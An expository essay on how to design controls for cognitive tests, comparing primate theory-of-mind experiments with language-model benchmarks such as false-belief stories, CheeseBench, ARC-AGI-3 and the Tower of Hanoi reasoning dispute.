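Every choice in this first stage brought food or no food, so the animals could learn from the results. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, a critical review of this research, reports that two of the four chimpanzees quickly came to choose the Knower's container more often than the Guesser's. But at least three rules would have produced that preference:

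- Follow the person who hid the food.
- Follow the person who stayed in the room.
- Follow the person who saw where the food went.

Randomising the container, the advisers' places and the person who played each part would not have distinguished between these rules, because the procedure had the Knower hide the food, stay in the room and see the food on every trial.

Povinelli and colleagues therefore added a second stage, a transfer test, which checks whether performance carries over to a procedure the subject has not practised. A third person hid the food while both advisers stayed in the room, and the Guesser had a paper bag over his head. Neither adviser had hidden the food or left the room, so the first two rules no longer favoured either of them. Over the 30 trials of this stage, each chimpanzee did about as well as in the last 50 trials of training. The researchers concluded that the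 results were consistent with chimpanzees being able to model what others see.

### What happened on the first few trials?

The chimpanzees still got food for choosing the Knower in the second stage, so they could have learned a new rule, such as "avoid the person with the bag". If they did, they should have started badly and then improved. Heyes, citing a 1994 paper by Povinelli, reports that they performed at chance at the beginning of that stage. By 1994, Povinelli and his colleagues had accepted that the experiments were not compelling evidence that chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing.

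An average over 30 trials can easily hide a start like that. Suppose an animal begins the new stage by following either adviser at random and then learns quickly, so that its chance of success on trial t is

0.9 − 0.4 × e^(−(t − 1)/5).

A learner that carries nothing over from training succeeds 50% of the time on the first test trial and averages 62% over the first five, but it averages 83% over all 30. If it had finished training at about 83%, its training and test results would look alike.

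The first trial is the cleanest evidence because the animal has had no feedback yet, but each animal has only one. Even if all four chimpanzees had chosen the Knower on their first trial, the probability of this happening by chance would have been 1 in 16, or about 6%. Four animals with one trial each can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however well they understand the task.

This is much less of a problem with a language model. A researcher can start each conversation afresh, give the model a different item and no feedback, and collect hundreds of first trials. But they are first trials only within the experiment, and the same procedure may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

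The same limit applies to animals. Call and Tomasello (2008) describe an experiment in which chimpanzees competed for food with a person in a glass booth. The chimpanzees preferred to approach the food from the side where an opaque barrier hid them from the person. They did so from the first trials, so they didn't learn this during the experiment. But they could have been following a rule from earlier in life, such as "take food from behind cover when a rival is near", without any idea of what the rival sees.

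Heyes makes the same point about experiments in which chimpanzees begged for food from one of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees showed no immediate preference for the person who could see them over the one whose view was blocked by a bucket, blindfold or screen. Heyes argues that even if they had chosen correctly every time from the start, this would have shown only that they used visible eyes as a cue, not why they did so.

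### The goggles test

Heyes's proposal was to make the deciding cue something the chimpanzee had never seen on anyone else. Her procedure had three stages:

1. The chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with a red rim and one with a blue rim. One pair is translucent and the other opaque, and half the animals get the opposite pairing of colour and type. From a distance, the pairs differ only in rim colour. The chimpanzee never sees another person or animal wearing either.
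2. It learns the original task, in which one adviser leaves the room.
3. Occasional probe trials now appear among the ordinary ones. Both advisers stay in the room and put on goggles while a third person hides the food. The chimpanzee gets a reward on every probe trial or on none, so it can't learn from them which adviser to choose.

A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the adviser in the translucent goggles, because it remembers seeing through that pair. Rules based on what people do should not be enough to pick out that adviser.

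| Possible rule | Training | Bag over the head | Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the person who hid the food | Works | No help | No help |
| Follow the person who stayed | Works | No help | No help |
| Follow the person whose eyes have a clear line to the food | Works | Works | No help |
| Avoid the person with the bag | No help | Works once learned | No help |
| Follow the person who could see | Works | Works | Works |

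Heyes also planned checks on the procedure. She would try to train other chimpanzees to tell opaque from translucent goggles with rims of the same colour, to make sure that the pairs had no other visible difference. A chimpanzee might dislike the opaque pair and avoid anyone wearing rims of that colour, so she would use rewards to make the animals equally willing to wear both. If that failed, she would replace the goggles with screens.

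Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a version of this test with 47 apes. Each ape first met a white cloth barrier up close. The barrier was opaque for some apes and see-through for others, but the two kinds looked identical from afar. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and then went behind the barrier. Someone in an ape costume moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, the researchers measured where each ape looked.

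Apes that had found the barrier opaque should expect the man to search the first box, since he would not have seen the object leave, while apes that had seen through the barrier should have no such expectation. Both groups watched the same video, so the video could not explain a difference between them.

The two measures gave different results. The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46), and in the opaque group seven went to the first box and six to the other. In total looking time, the opaque group favored the first box (p = 0.019), the see-through group showed no significant preference (p = 0.42), and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033, 30 apes). If the usual 5% risk of a false alarm were split between the two measures, each would need a p value below 0.025, and the difference between the groups would miss that threshold. Kano and colleagues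 had reason to trust looking time more, because recent studies had found it more consistent, but the evidence is only suggestive.

Other versions of the test also produced different results. Kano and colleagues recount that chimpanzees failed when they had to beg from, or follow the gaze of, a person in a see-through visor or mask, but succeeded when they competed for food and tried to steal it from behind a screen they knew to be opaque. Eighteen-month-old infants passed a version with blindfolds. Chimpanzees may care more about what a rival can see than what a helper can. If so, the failures reflect motivation more than understanding.

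Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue in *More rope tricks* that further task variants will never support strong inferences about chimpanzees' higher-order causal reasoning. A sceptic can always propose another rule after the fact, but some rules are much less plausible than others. An animal might well learn "follow the person who stayed" from its training, but if it has never seen anyone wear a particular pair of goggles, a rule about their rim colour must come from wearing them itself.

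### Matched controls and more than one procedure

A matched control condition changes only what the tested ability depends on. For example, the apes in Kano and colleagues' two groups differed only in what they knew about the barrier. Heyes (2015) recommends combining the goggles method with inanimate control stimuli. If an ape responds the same way when an object replaces the person, it is probably responding to movement or position rather than to what the person can see.

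A comparison can be useless if the procedures are poorly matched. Chimpanzees learned to follow the Knower, the person who had hidden the food, and rhesus monkeys did not. But Heyes found that in the monkeys' version the Knower moved around the room after hiding the food, so the monkeys had to remember who had been present. Any difference in memory or attention could explain their failure, so the result doesn't establish that only apes understand seeing.

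The flanker task raises a similar problem when used with language models. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), six open models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. They were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but only about 40–60% accurate when the outer letters called for the other response. The models may have been unable to ignore the outer letters, or unable to find the middle one. De Langis and colleagues say their results can't distinguish between these explanations. A matched control could use the same strings and ask only which letter is in the middle.

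Testing one ability with several procedures helps if the procedures have different weaknesses. Suppose a system without the ability has a 30% chance of passing any one of three tests by a shortcut. If each test needs a different shortcut, and having one doesn't make the others more likely, the system passes all three less than 3% of the time. If the same shortcut works on all three, it passes them all 30% of the time, as often as it would pass a single test.

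Different procedures may also give conflicting results. Heyes describes a version of the adviser task for children, in which four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds. But the children who consistently chose the Knower were no more likely than the others to answer correctly when asked what the Guesser could see while out of the room. So at least one of the two tests was measuring something other than an understanding of seeing.

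*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual arena in which AI systems or people can attempt tasks adapted from animal research. Its library includes over 12,000 tasks on object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, and over 260,000 basic tasks on using the arena. The basic tasks are useful as controls, because an agent that can't steer around a wall will fail to find a hidden reward whether or not it remembers where the reward is. But a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee a variety of procedures. If a program generates most of the object permanence tasks by moving the same wall and reward around, an agent may be able to solve them with a single shortcut.

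### When the rules reverse without warning

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, apply the first-trial idea many times within one session. A person or model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers "left" or "right", and receives $25 or $5 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. After a while, the right answers for all four words reverse without announcement. The first answer after the switch should be wrong, because the person or model has no way to know about the change. The test is the answer to the next word, which the person or model has not yet seen under the new rules.

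| System that knows the old answers | First word after the switch | Next, different word |
|---|---|---|
| Relearns each word separately | 0% | 0% |
| Infers that all the answers have reversed | 0% | 100% |
| Starts guessing after the switch | 50% | 50% |

The score on the first word is a useful control. If it were near 50%, the system might have been guessing, and its later answers would be weak evidence of how it handles change.

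Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if answers on the trial after the first error were right significantly more often than chance. Language models produced such sessions less often than people did, though larger open models produced them more often than smaller ones. In these sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial and then rose to over 90% for people and about 80% for models.

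The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng and Wang chose those sessions for their high scores on that trial. A session with 20 switches, for example, would need at least 15 right answers (75%) to qualify on a one-sided test. The share of sessions that qualify is a better measure, though it still includes some lucky ones, since a test at the 5% level lets through up to one in 20 sessions of pure guessing.

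At the first switch, a system cannot know that all four words reverse together unless the instructions include this. It can learn the pattern from the first few switches and apply it to the rest, much as Harlow's monkeys learned how to use the first trial of each new problem. Success at the later switches shows that the system can use the structure of the task, but a researcher would have to report each switch separately to show how much of this the system learned during the session.

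Zeng and Wang also looked inside the open models for a sign of the inference. When models made the inference, their internal values tended to represent the hidden context consistently across different words. Training the upper layers towards this arrangement made sessions with inference 2.7 times as common. This is a different kind of evidence from the answers, and it supports the view that the arrangement helps models infer the switch.

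Models had done much worse on an older type of test, card sorting. In De Langis and colleagues' study, models from 2024 sorted 102 cards by colour, shape or number, and had to work out from feedback which rule currently applied. The rule changed every 10 to 15 cards, and the instructions said that it would. The models were right on 27–44% of the cards, compared with 70–80% for people. A system that ignored the feedback and always sorted by colour would have been right on about a third.

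De Langis and colleagues averaged over 30 versions of the prompt, made from three wordings of the instructions and ten layouts, so the phrasing of any one version is unlikely to explain the low scores. But all 30 versions used the same procedure. Accuracy fell as the conversation grew longer, so the models may have struggled with its length as well as with the changing rules. They also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results are not a guide to how current reasoning models perform.

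### False beliefs, in stories and out of them

The most disputed test of this kind for language models uses short stories. For example, Mara puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves them to a bag. The model must say where Mara will look first. The right answer is the drawer, because Mara falsely believes her keys are still there. A model could also get this right by naming the first place mentioned in the story, or by remembering how such stories usually go.

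Language models often match or beat people on story tasks about mental states, but earlier studies also found that they fail after simple modifications, according to the overview in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (Frank, 2023) cites one of those studies, *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (Ullman, 2023). Frank thinks the models' capacities are remarkable but that it is unclear what abstractions support them, and that methods from research on children can help to find out. The failures concern models from 2023 and earlier, so they are little evidence of what current models can do.

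Testing a system on one version of a story is not enough. If Mara watches through the window while her brother moves the keys from the drawer to the bag, she should look in the bag. A system that has learned the usual pattern will still say "the drawer", so the altered story is a conflict item.

But a model that answers it wrongly may have followed the pattern, or it may have missed the step from "watches through the window" to "knows where the keys are". A tester can ask separately whether Mara saw her brother move the keys. If the model says yes and still sends her to the drawer, it had the fact it needed and did not use it. Without the altered versions, success on the simple one is weak evidence of reasoning, though defenders of the models can point out that failure on a complicated version doesn't prove that the success was a trick.

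A small set of matched stories does better than either version alone. The table gives the right answer in each.

| | Keys start in the drawer | Keys start in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Mara is away when they move | Drawer | Bag |
| Mara watches them move | Bag | Drawer |

A system that always names the first place gets two of the four stories right, and so does one that always names the place where the keys are now. A system that guesses gets all four right only one time in 16. But a system could still pass by learning to associate the word "watches" with the second place.

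The goggles test suggests a way to close that gap. The tester invents a material, "velm", and tells the model beforehand either that people can see through velm or that they can't. Then Mara stands behind a sheet of velm while her brother moves the keys. The story is identical in both conditions, but the right answer is different, so any rule that uses only the story will score 50%. Passing would show that the model's answer depends on what Mara could see and not on the form of the story. It would not prove that the model has a concept of seeing, because the model has read a great deal about transparent and opaque things.

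The alterations become less useful once they are public. The training data for a model trained after 2023 may include the altered stories as well as the originals, so passing them now is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023.

Sohail and colleagues change the procedure more radically. Their system plays repeated games against an opponent and earns points by anticipating what the opponent will do, rather than answering a question about a character as an outside reader of a story.

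### What payoffs leave out

One of the games was rock-paper-scissors. Language models have habits in the usual version of this game, so Sohail and colleagues replaced the three choices with the letters J, Q and Z. Each player played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, which differed in how many steps ahead they reasoned. The order of the opponents varied so that players did not always get practice against an easy one before facing a hard one.

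In the other game, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, and the opponent was an employer who could inspect or not. The opponent was a program that adapted to the player's expectations over 150 rounds. Some models chose a move directly, while others first had to predict the opponent's move, and that prediction determined their choice.

| Player | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first |
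|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with predictions did about as well as people, and the rest did worse. Sohail and colleagues tested three models with and without asking them to predict the opponent's move first, and all three earned much more when they predicted. These gains alone don't show that thinking about the opponent helped, because only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse, although its payoff rose by more than half.

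Sohail and colleagues found that players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.735 across the eight groups (though with so few groups the true value could be almost anywhere above zero). Perhaps having to predict made the models less repetitive, and so harder for the program to exploit. A matched control could ask a model to write down something irrelevant before each move, or simply to vary its choices. If its payoff rose as much as it did with prediction, the gain from predicting would not be evidence of reasoning about the opponent.

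The payoffs can't say which strategy produced them, so Sohail and colleagues fitted rival strategies to the full sequence of choices. For the employee game, they were:

- Reinforcement learning, which repeats choices that have paid well and ignores the opponent.
- Fictitious play, which tracks how often the opponent has made each choice and responds to the likeliest one.
- Influence play, which also allows for the opponent's reactions to the player's own choices.
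- A fixed mixture of choices, with no learning from round to round.

Each strategy gives a probability for every choice the player made. The researchers compared how well each strategy would predict choices left out of the fitting, and checked whether the best one, run as a simulated player, behaved like real players. The comparison depends on rounds where the strategies predict different choices, so those rounds are in effect the game's conflict items. Influence play fitted people's choices best.

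Sohail and colleagues conclude that language models also showed signs of this kind of reasoning, to degrees that varied with developer and model size. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent, and did better than the human players.

The researchers compared only the strategies they thought of, so the result does not rule out a simpler rule that they did not fit. The conditions were also unequal, because people had three or four seconds for each choice while GPT-5 could reason at length. Still, the study addresses one criticism of the stories, because a model that had only memorised how false-belief tales end would have had no advantage in a game of J, Q and Z.

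### Nine mazes and boxes

Task instructions can supply much of a shortcut, because a system can use them to choose a practised routine. One remedy is to leave them out. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic experiments on rats and mice, including mazes, a box with two levers and a memory task, into small worlds drawn with text characters. A language model receives the same general prompt for all nine. The prompt explains how to move and recommends paying attention to rewards, but does not state the goal, which the model has to work out from the rewards, as a rat would.

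Averaged over the nine tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, rodents on 78.9%, the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 68.0%, and an agent that moved at random on 38.0%. The models differed most in a maze with eight arms, four of which held food. The task is to collect all the food without entering any arm twice. Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial, and no open model solved more than 10%.

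Bugaud calls Claude Opus 4.7 the first system in the evaluation to match or exceed the rodents, but the comparison favours the models. Each model played every task in three visual layouts, and its score for a task is its best result of the three. Most of the commercial models had ten trials in each layout. A model with an 80% chance of success in every layout would average 90% on this measure, because taking the best of three noisy results tends to select a lucky one. That increase is enough to account for the lead over the rodents. The rodent figures are approximations that Bugaud derived from published learning curves for animals in other versions of the tasks.

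Changing the procedure can also create a new shortcut. In the original water maze, a rat swims until it finds a platform hidden under the surface, and it learns the platform's location over several sessions. In the text version, the map shows the platform as a symbol. A simple program that looks for the symbol and takes the shortest route succeeds every time without learning anything about the place. A model that guesses what the symbol means could do the same, so its score is poor evidence of spatial learning.

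CheeseBench covers six abilities, but four of them have only one task each. The three mazes for spatial learning and the two tasks for working memory allow some comparison between procedures. But a high score for instrumental conditioning comes entirely from the box with two levers.

The interface between the model and the test affected scores as much as the choice of model. Bugaud varied one interface setting at a time with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and average scores ranged from 20% to 57%. The model scored 57.0% when it saw only the last observation and 26.7% when it saw the last ten. It scored 51.9% when it planned four moves at a time and 20.0% when it planned sixteen. Each average comes from about 135 trials, so a 30-point gap is too large to be noise, though a difference of a few points could be. Bugaud concludes that the results reflect the model and its interface together.

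### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's puzzle test, also gives no instructions. Instead of completing a grid from worked examples, the system acts in an interactive environment, sees what changes, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Familiarity with the old format helps much less here. People can solve all the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's own paper.

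ARC Prize's results page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the model two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, controls what is kept from earlier steps and carries out the model's actions. ARC Prize obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's model, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text available to it at each step).

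The 37-point gap can't be progress in the model, which did not improve that much in a day. But the harness did not solve the environments by itself, and 62.7% without OpenAI's features is already a very large advance on 0.50%. So neither OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test nor the title of The Next Web's report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), is quite right.

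The gap's meaning depends on what the features do. In a long game, a model may work out a rule early and lose it later because the record has grown too long. If OpenAI's features only keep such discoveries available, the Standard score understates how well Astra infers rules. If they also help to organise the search or decide which observations matter, they do part of what the test is meant to measure. A tester can't distinguish these possibilities from two totals alone, and would have to switch the features off one at a time and give other models equivalent help.

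ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare models because other models can run under the same conditions. Someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own context management may care more about the 99.9% figure. ARC Prize does not claim that either result shows Astra has general intelligence.

Withholding instructions also protects a test only while its procedure is new. A developer who wants a better score can build other games without instructions and train a model to explore them. That training might teach a general exploration skill, or only habits that suit games of this kind. An unfamiliar task with a different kind of world, different actions and a different form of feedback could show which, but more environments from the same designers would not.

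## How can one tell a lost shortcut from a harder test?

Suppose a system scores 80% on a test, then 60% after a researcher adds a control such as new spellings, new rules or an unfamiliar procedure. The score may have dropped because the control removed a shortcut. But the control may also have added an auxiliary demand, a difficulty separate from the ability the test is meant to measure, or left some items with no right answer.

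These explanations predict different patterns of failure.

| Explanation | Where the score falls | Typical wrong answers | What should raise the score again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control removed a shortcut | Items on which the shortcut used to work | The answers the shortcut would give | Restoring the shortcut |
| The control added an auxiliary demand | All altered items, even those with no shortcut to lose | Slips typical of the new difficulty, such as miscounting | Practice with the format, or a simpler way to answer |
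| Some altered items are faulty | Those items, for nearly every solver | Strong solvers agree on another answer, or find none | Correcting the items |

Wrong answers can help tell a lost shortcut from a harder test. In the baker problem, the original answer was 66 and the answer to the first variant was 58. A model that answers 66 to the variant has probably remembered the original, while one that answers 57 has probably made a slip. Several explanations can be true of the same test, so the total score seldom shows why a model did worse.

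### The dogs that followed the container

Psychologists once concluded from a hidden-object task that dogs lack object permanence. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did not reliably look behind the screen.

The container was meant to stop dogs from finding the food just by returning to where they last saw it, which is all they have to do when they see it go behind a screen. But as Voudouris and colleagues recount, later research found that the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the food. Studies using several independent measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence.

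### Asking the same thing in an easier way

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) looked for the same problem in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These models are now old, and none was fine-tuned. Each experiment compared a more demanding test of an ability with a less demanding one.

For grammar, the demanding method showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct, 1 or 2. The easier method measured the probability the model assigned to each sentence and counted the model as right if the grammatical one was more probable. Models generally did better with the easier method, and the gap was smaller for larger models (p = 0.046). The gap was also smaller for larger models when they predicted the last word of a passage or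 completed number patterns. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the trend was not statistically significant.

The grammar experiment is the fairest of these comparisons because guessing scores 50% with either method. For the number patterns, the demanding method had the model write the answer, while the easier one compared the probabilities of listed options. A model that cannot do the task will sometimes give the highest probability to the right option by chance, but will hardly ever write it unaided. Guessing therefore accounts for part of the gap in scores between the two methods, and for most of it in the weakest models.

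Hu and Frank distinguish demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Putting the sums into stories adds a demand, because the solver also has to interpret the stories.

### When new text splits into different pieces

Some task demands affect language models but not people. A common number such as 99 may be a single token, while a long number is split into several. Voudouris and colleagues point out that this makes sums such as 100100100 + 999999 difficult, and that models do much better when researchers reduce this tokenization problem. If a tester changes the baker's 12 trays to 12,847, the arithmetic gets harder and the number is also tokenized differently. Choosing new values with the same number of tokens as the old ones would avoid the change in tokenization.

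Respelling a language also breaks up familiar tokens. The table gives the scores from Khouja and colleagues' check, in which separating the letters did not help their model, Aya-23-35B.

| How the model received the text | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Each letter as its own token | 5.3% | 3.5% |

They argue that tokens therefore do not explain the drop. But separating the letters shrank the gap between the spellings by lowering the score on the originals. The original spelling may have helped because the model had learned the words or because it handles familiar tokens more easily, and the scores are too low to show which.

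### Two ways to underrate a model

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two errors researchers make when they hold models to human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always means the model lacks the ability, and "mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a successful strategy because people use a different one.

Auxiliary demands are only one reason a system may fail a test of an ability it has. It may also have too little room to compute. For example, a model may fail a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out the steps. One process may also interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network had already formed a general method, but memorised answers lowered its scores on new sums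 until further training removed those answers. So evidence that a system uses a shortcut is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

This question arises in a dispute about letter puzzles. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat people on these puzzles. The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People also have to step through the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it.

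The reply is plausible, and a matched control could test it. The tester would show the model the shuffled alphabet and ask only which letter comes two places after K. If the model can answer that but still fails the analogies, difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the failures.

### When an unusual method counts as inference

Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general a method is. They would count a method that works for any sum as competence at addition, even if no person adds that way, but not a table of memorised sums, because it can't handle a new one.

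A system might rank people by age from statements such as "Anna is older than Ben" by giving everyone a number, adjusting the numbers until they satisfy every statement, and then comparing them. People seldom reason like this, but the method gives the right answer whenever the statements determine who is older, so it should count as inference.

A system might instead score each person by counting how often they appear as the older one and subtracting how often they appear as the younger. If Anna is older than Ben, Ben than Carl, and Carl than Dora, this rule correctly puts Anna above Dora. But if Carl is also older than Eve and Finn, his total is 3 − 1 = 2 and Anna's is 1, so the rule wrongly makes Carl older than Anna. The rule is a shortcut even though it uses the stated relations and its answers often change when those relations change. A test made only of simple chains would not expose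 it.

A method can be general without working at every size. Few people could multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but we don't conclude from this that they can't multiply. The range a method must cover depends on the claim being tested, and the researcher should set that range before finding out where the system fails. Looking inside the model can help to identify its method, though Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern researchers find in a network can contribute little to the network's behavior.

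### Four puzzles and a collapse

A 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) raised all these problems. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
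| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

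Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, blamed the design of the tests. Among his objections, he was indisputably right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and that Shojaee and colleagues had counted those puzzles as failures. They have since dropped those puzzles but maintain that their conclusion stands because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

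Lawsen also argues that the models ran into their output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 and does not. However, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models deliberately stopped early, as one did "to avoid making this too long". A model that only stopped early would leave an unfinished list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

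When Lawsen asked for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, the models succeeded very often, though he admits he ran too few trials. Asking for a program means the models don't have to write out thousands of moves, but it may also bring back a shortcut. The program is a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that models have probably seen it in training.

Familiarity may matter for the lists of moves too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect large River Crossing puzzles are rarer online. But the puzzles also differ in difficulty. Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that gives each next move, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to how much thought it needs.

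### Could small slips look like a collapse?

If a model knows the method but has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, it will solve the five-disk tower 73% of the time, the eight-disk tower 8% of the time and the ten-disk tower almost never. Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this idea by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can make errors even when its word choice isn't random.

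The rate of slips per move must rise as the puzzle grows, though. At a constant rate, a model that solves five disks 95% of the time would solve eight disks 66% of the time, but the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its reasoning were almost never right with eight disks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest why. A model's attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier text to use, is slightly imprecise, and the errors add up over a long task until they produce a wrong token. They derive the formula

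a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where a is accuracy, c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, and q is the number of directions in which the model might plausibly err. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If such a model is right 50% of the time at some length, it is right 94% of the time at half that length and 16% at double. Each extra disk doubles the length of a Tower of Hanoi solution, so adding two disks would lower the model's accuracy from 94% to 16%. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this would look like a collapse, even though the model works the same way throughout.

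The formula fitted most results from eight kinds of task, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely in one case. A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove the cause, and the formula does not explain why models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. But it does show that a steep fall in accuracy is weak evidence that reasoning has broken down.

Writing 255 moves without such a slip is an auxiliary demand if the claim is that a model understands how to solve the puzzle, but it is part of what is being tested if the claim is that a model can carry out a long procedure unaided.

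### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running ten trials for each size. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which is further evidence against the output limit as the cause. But the model now also had to work out its next moves from a half-finished position.

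*LEAD* (2026) has a design that could help answer this question. It gives the model the solution strategy, then compares writing the whole solution in one response with making a single move from the current position. If a model gets the single moves right but the whole solutions wrong, the build-up of earlier text is a likely cause.

Among River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, with every actor always beside the right agent. This routine takes 197 crossings, so the result is good evidence that the model could repeat a simple pattern for a long time, but little evidence that it could plan. The hardest puzzle was five pairs with a boat for three. The model had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a boat for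 two. Shojaee and colleagues had seen models fail on puzzles of this kind at three pairs, so evidently not all reasoning models failed that early, even in 2025.

### Giving people the altered items

If people with no shortcut to lose also do worse on altered items, the alteration has probably made the items harder. Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 monolingual English speakers with university degrees one of six easy linguistics puzzles, in either its original spelling or a new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one.

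The 5.7-point drop is uncertain. A regression puts it between zero and about 12 points, and only half the participants beat random guessing. Participants also tended to spend less time on the respelled puzzles, so some may have given up sooner.

For language models on the same six puzzles, Khouja and colleagues report an average drop of 8.6 points in the main text but 12.8 in an appendix. Subtracting the human drop leaves about 3 or 7 points to attribute to lost knowledge. For reasoning models the reported drop was 5.8 points, which leaves nothing. But none of the six languages was widely known. On the puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, which the human trial did not include, respelling lowered the models' scores by 57 to 59 points, far more than unfamiliar spelling lowered people's scores in the trial.

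Comparing models with people can't reveal every way a change makes a test harder. People don't read in tokens, so a change that doesn't affect their scores may still make the test harder for a model.

### Controls on the control

A tester can measure how much harder an alteration makes a test by applying it where there is no shortcut to lose. For the linguistics puzzles, this could mean inventing a language, writing puzzles in it that are as hard as the Italian ones, and respelling both sets. The invented language can't have appeared in any model's training data, so a drop in scores on its puzzles estimates how much harder respelling makes them. Any further drop on the Italian puzzles is evidence that respelling also stopped the model from using its knowledge of Italian.

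Practice trials can reduce the demands of an unfamiliar format. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Such examples can also teach the ability being tested or reveal a pattern in the answers, so the safest ones use the unfamiliar format for a different, easier task and put the right answers in random positions.

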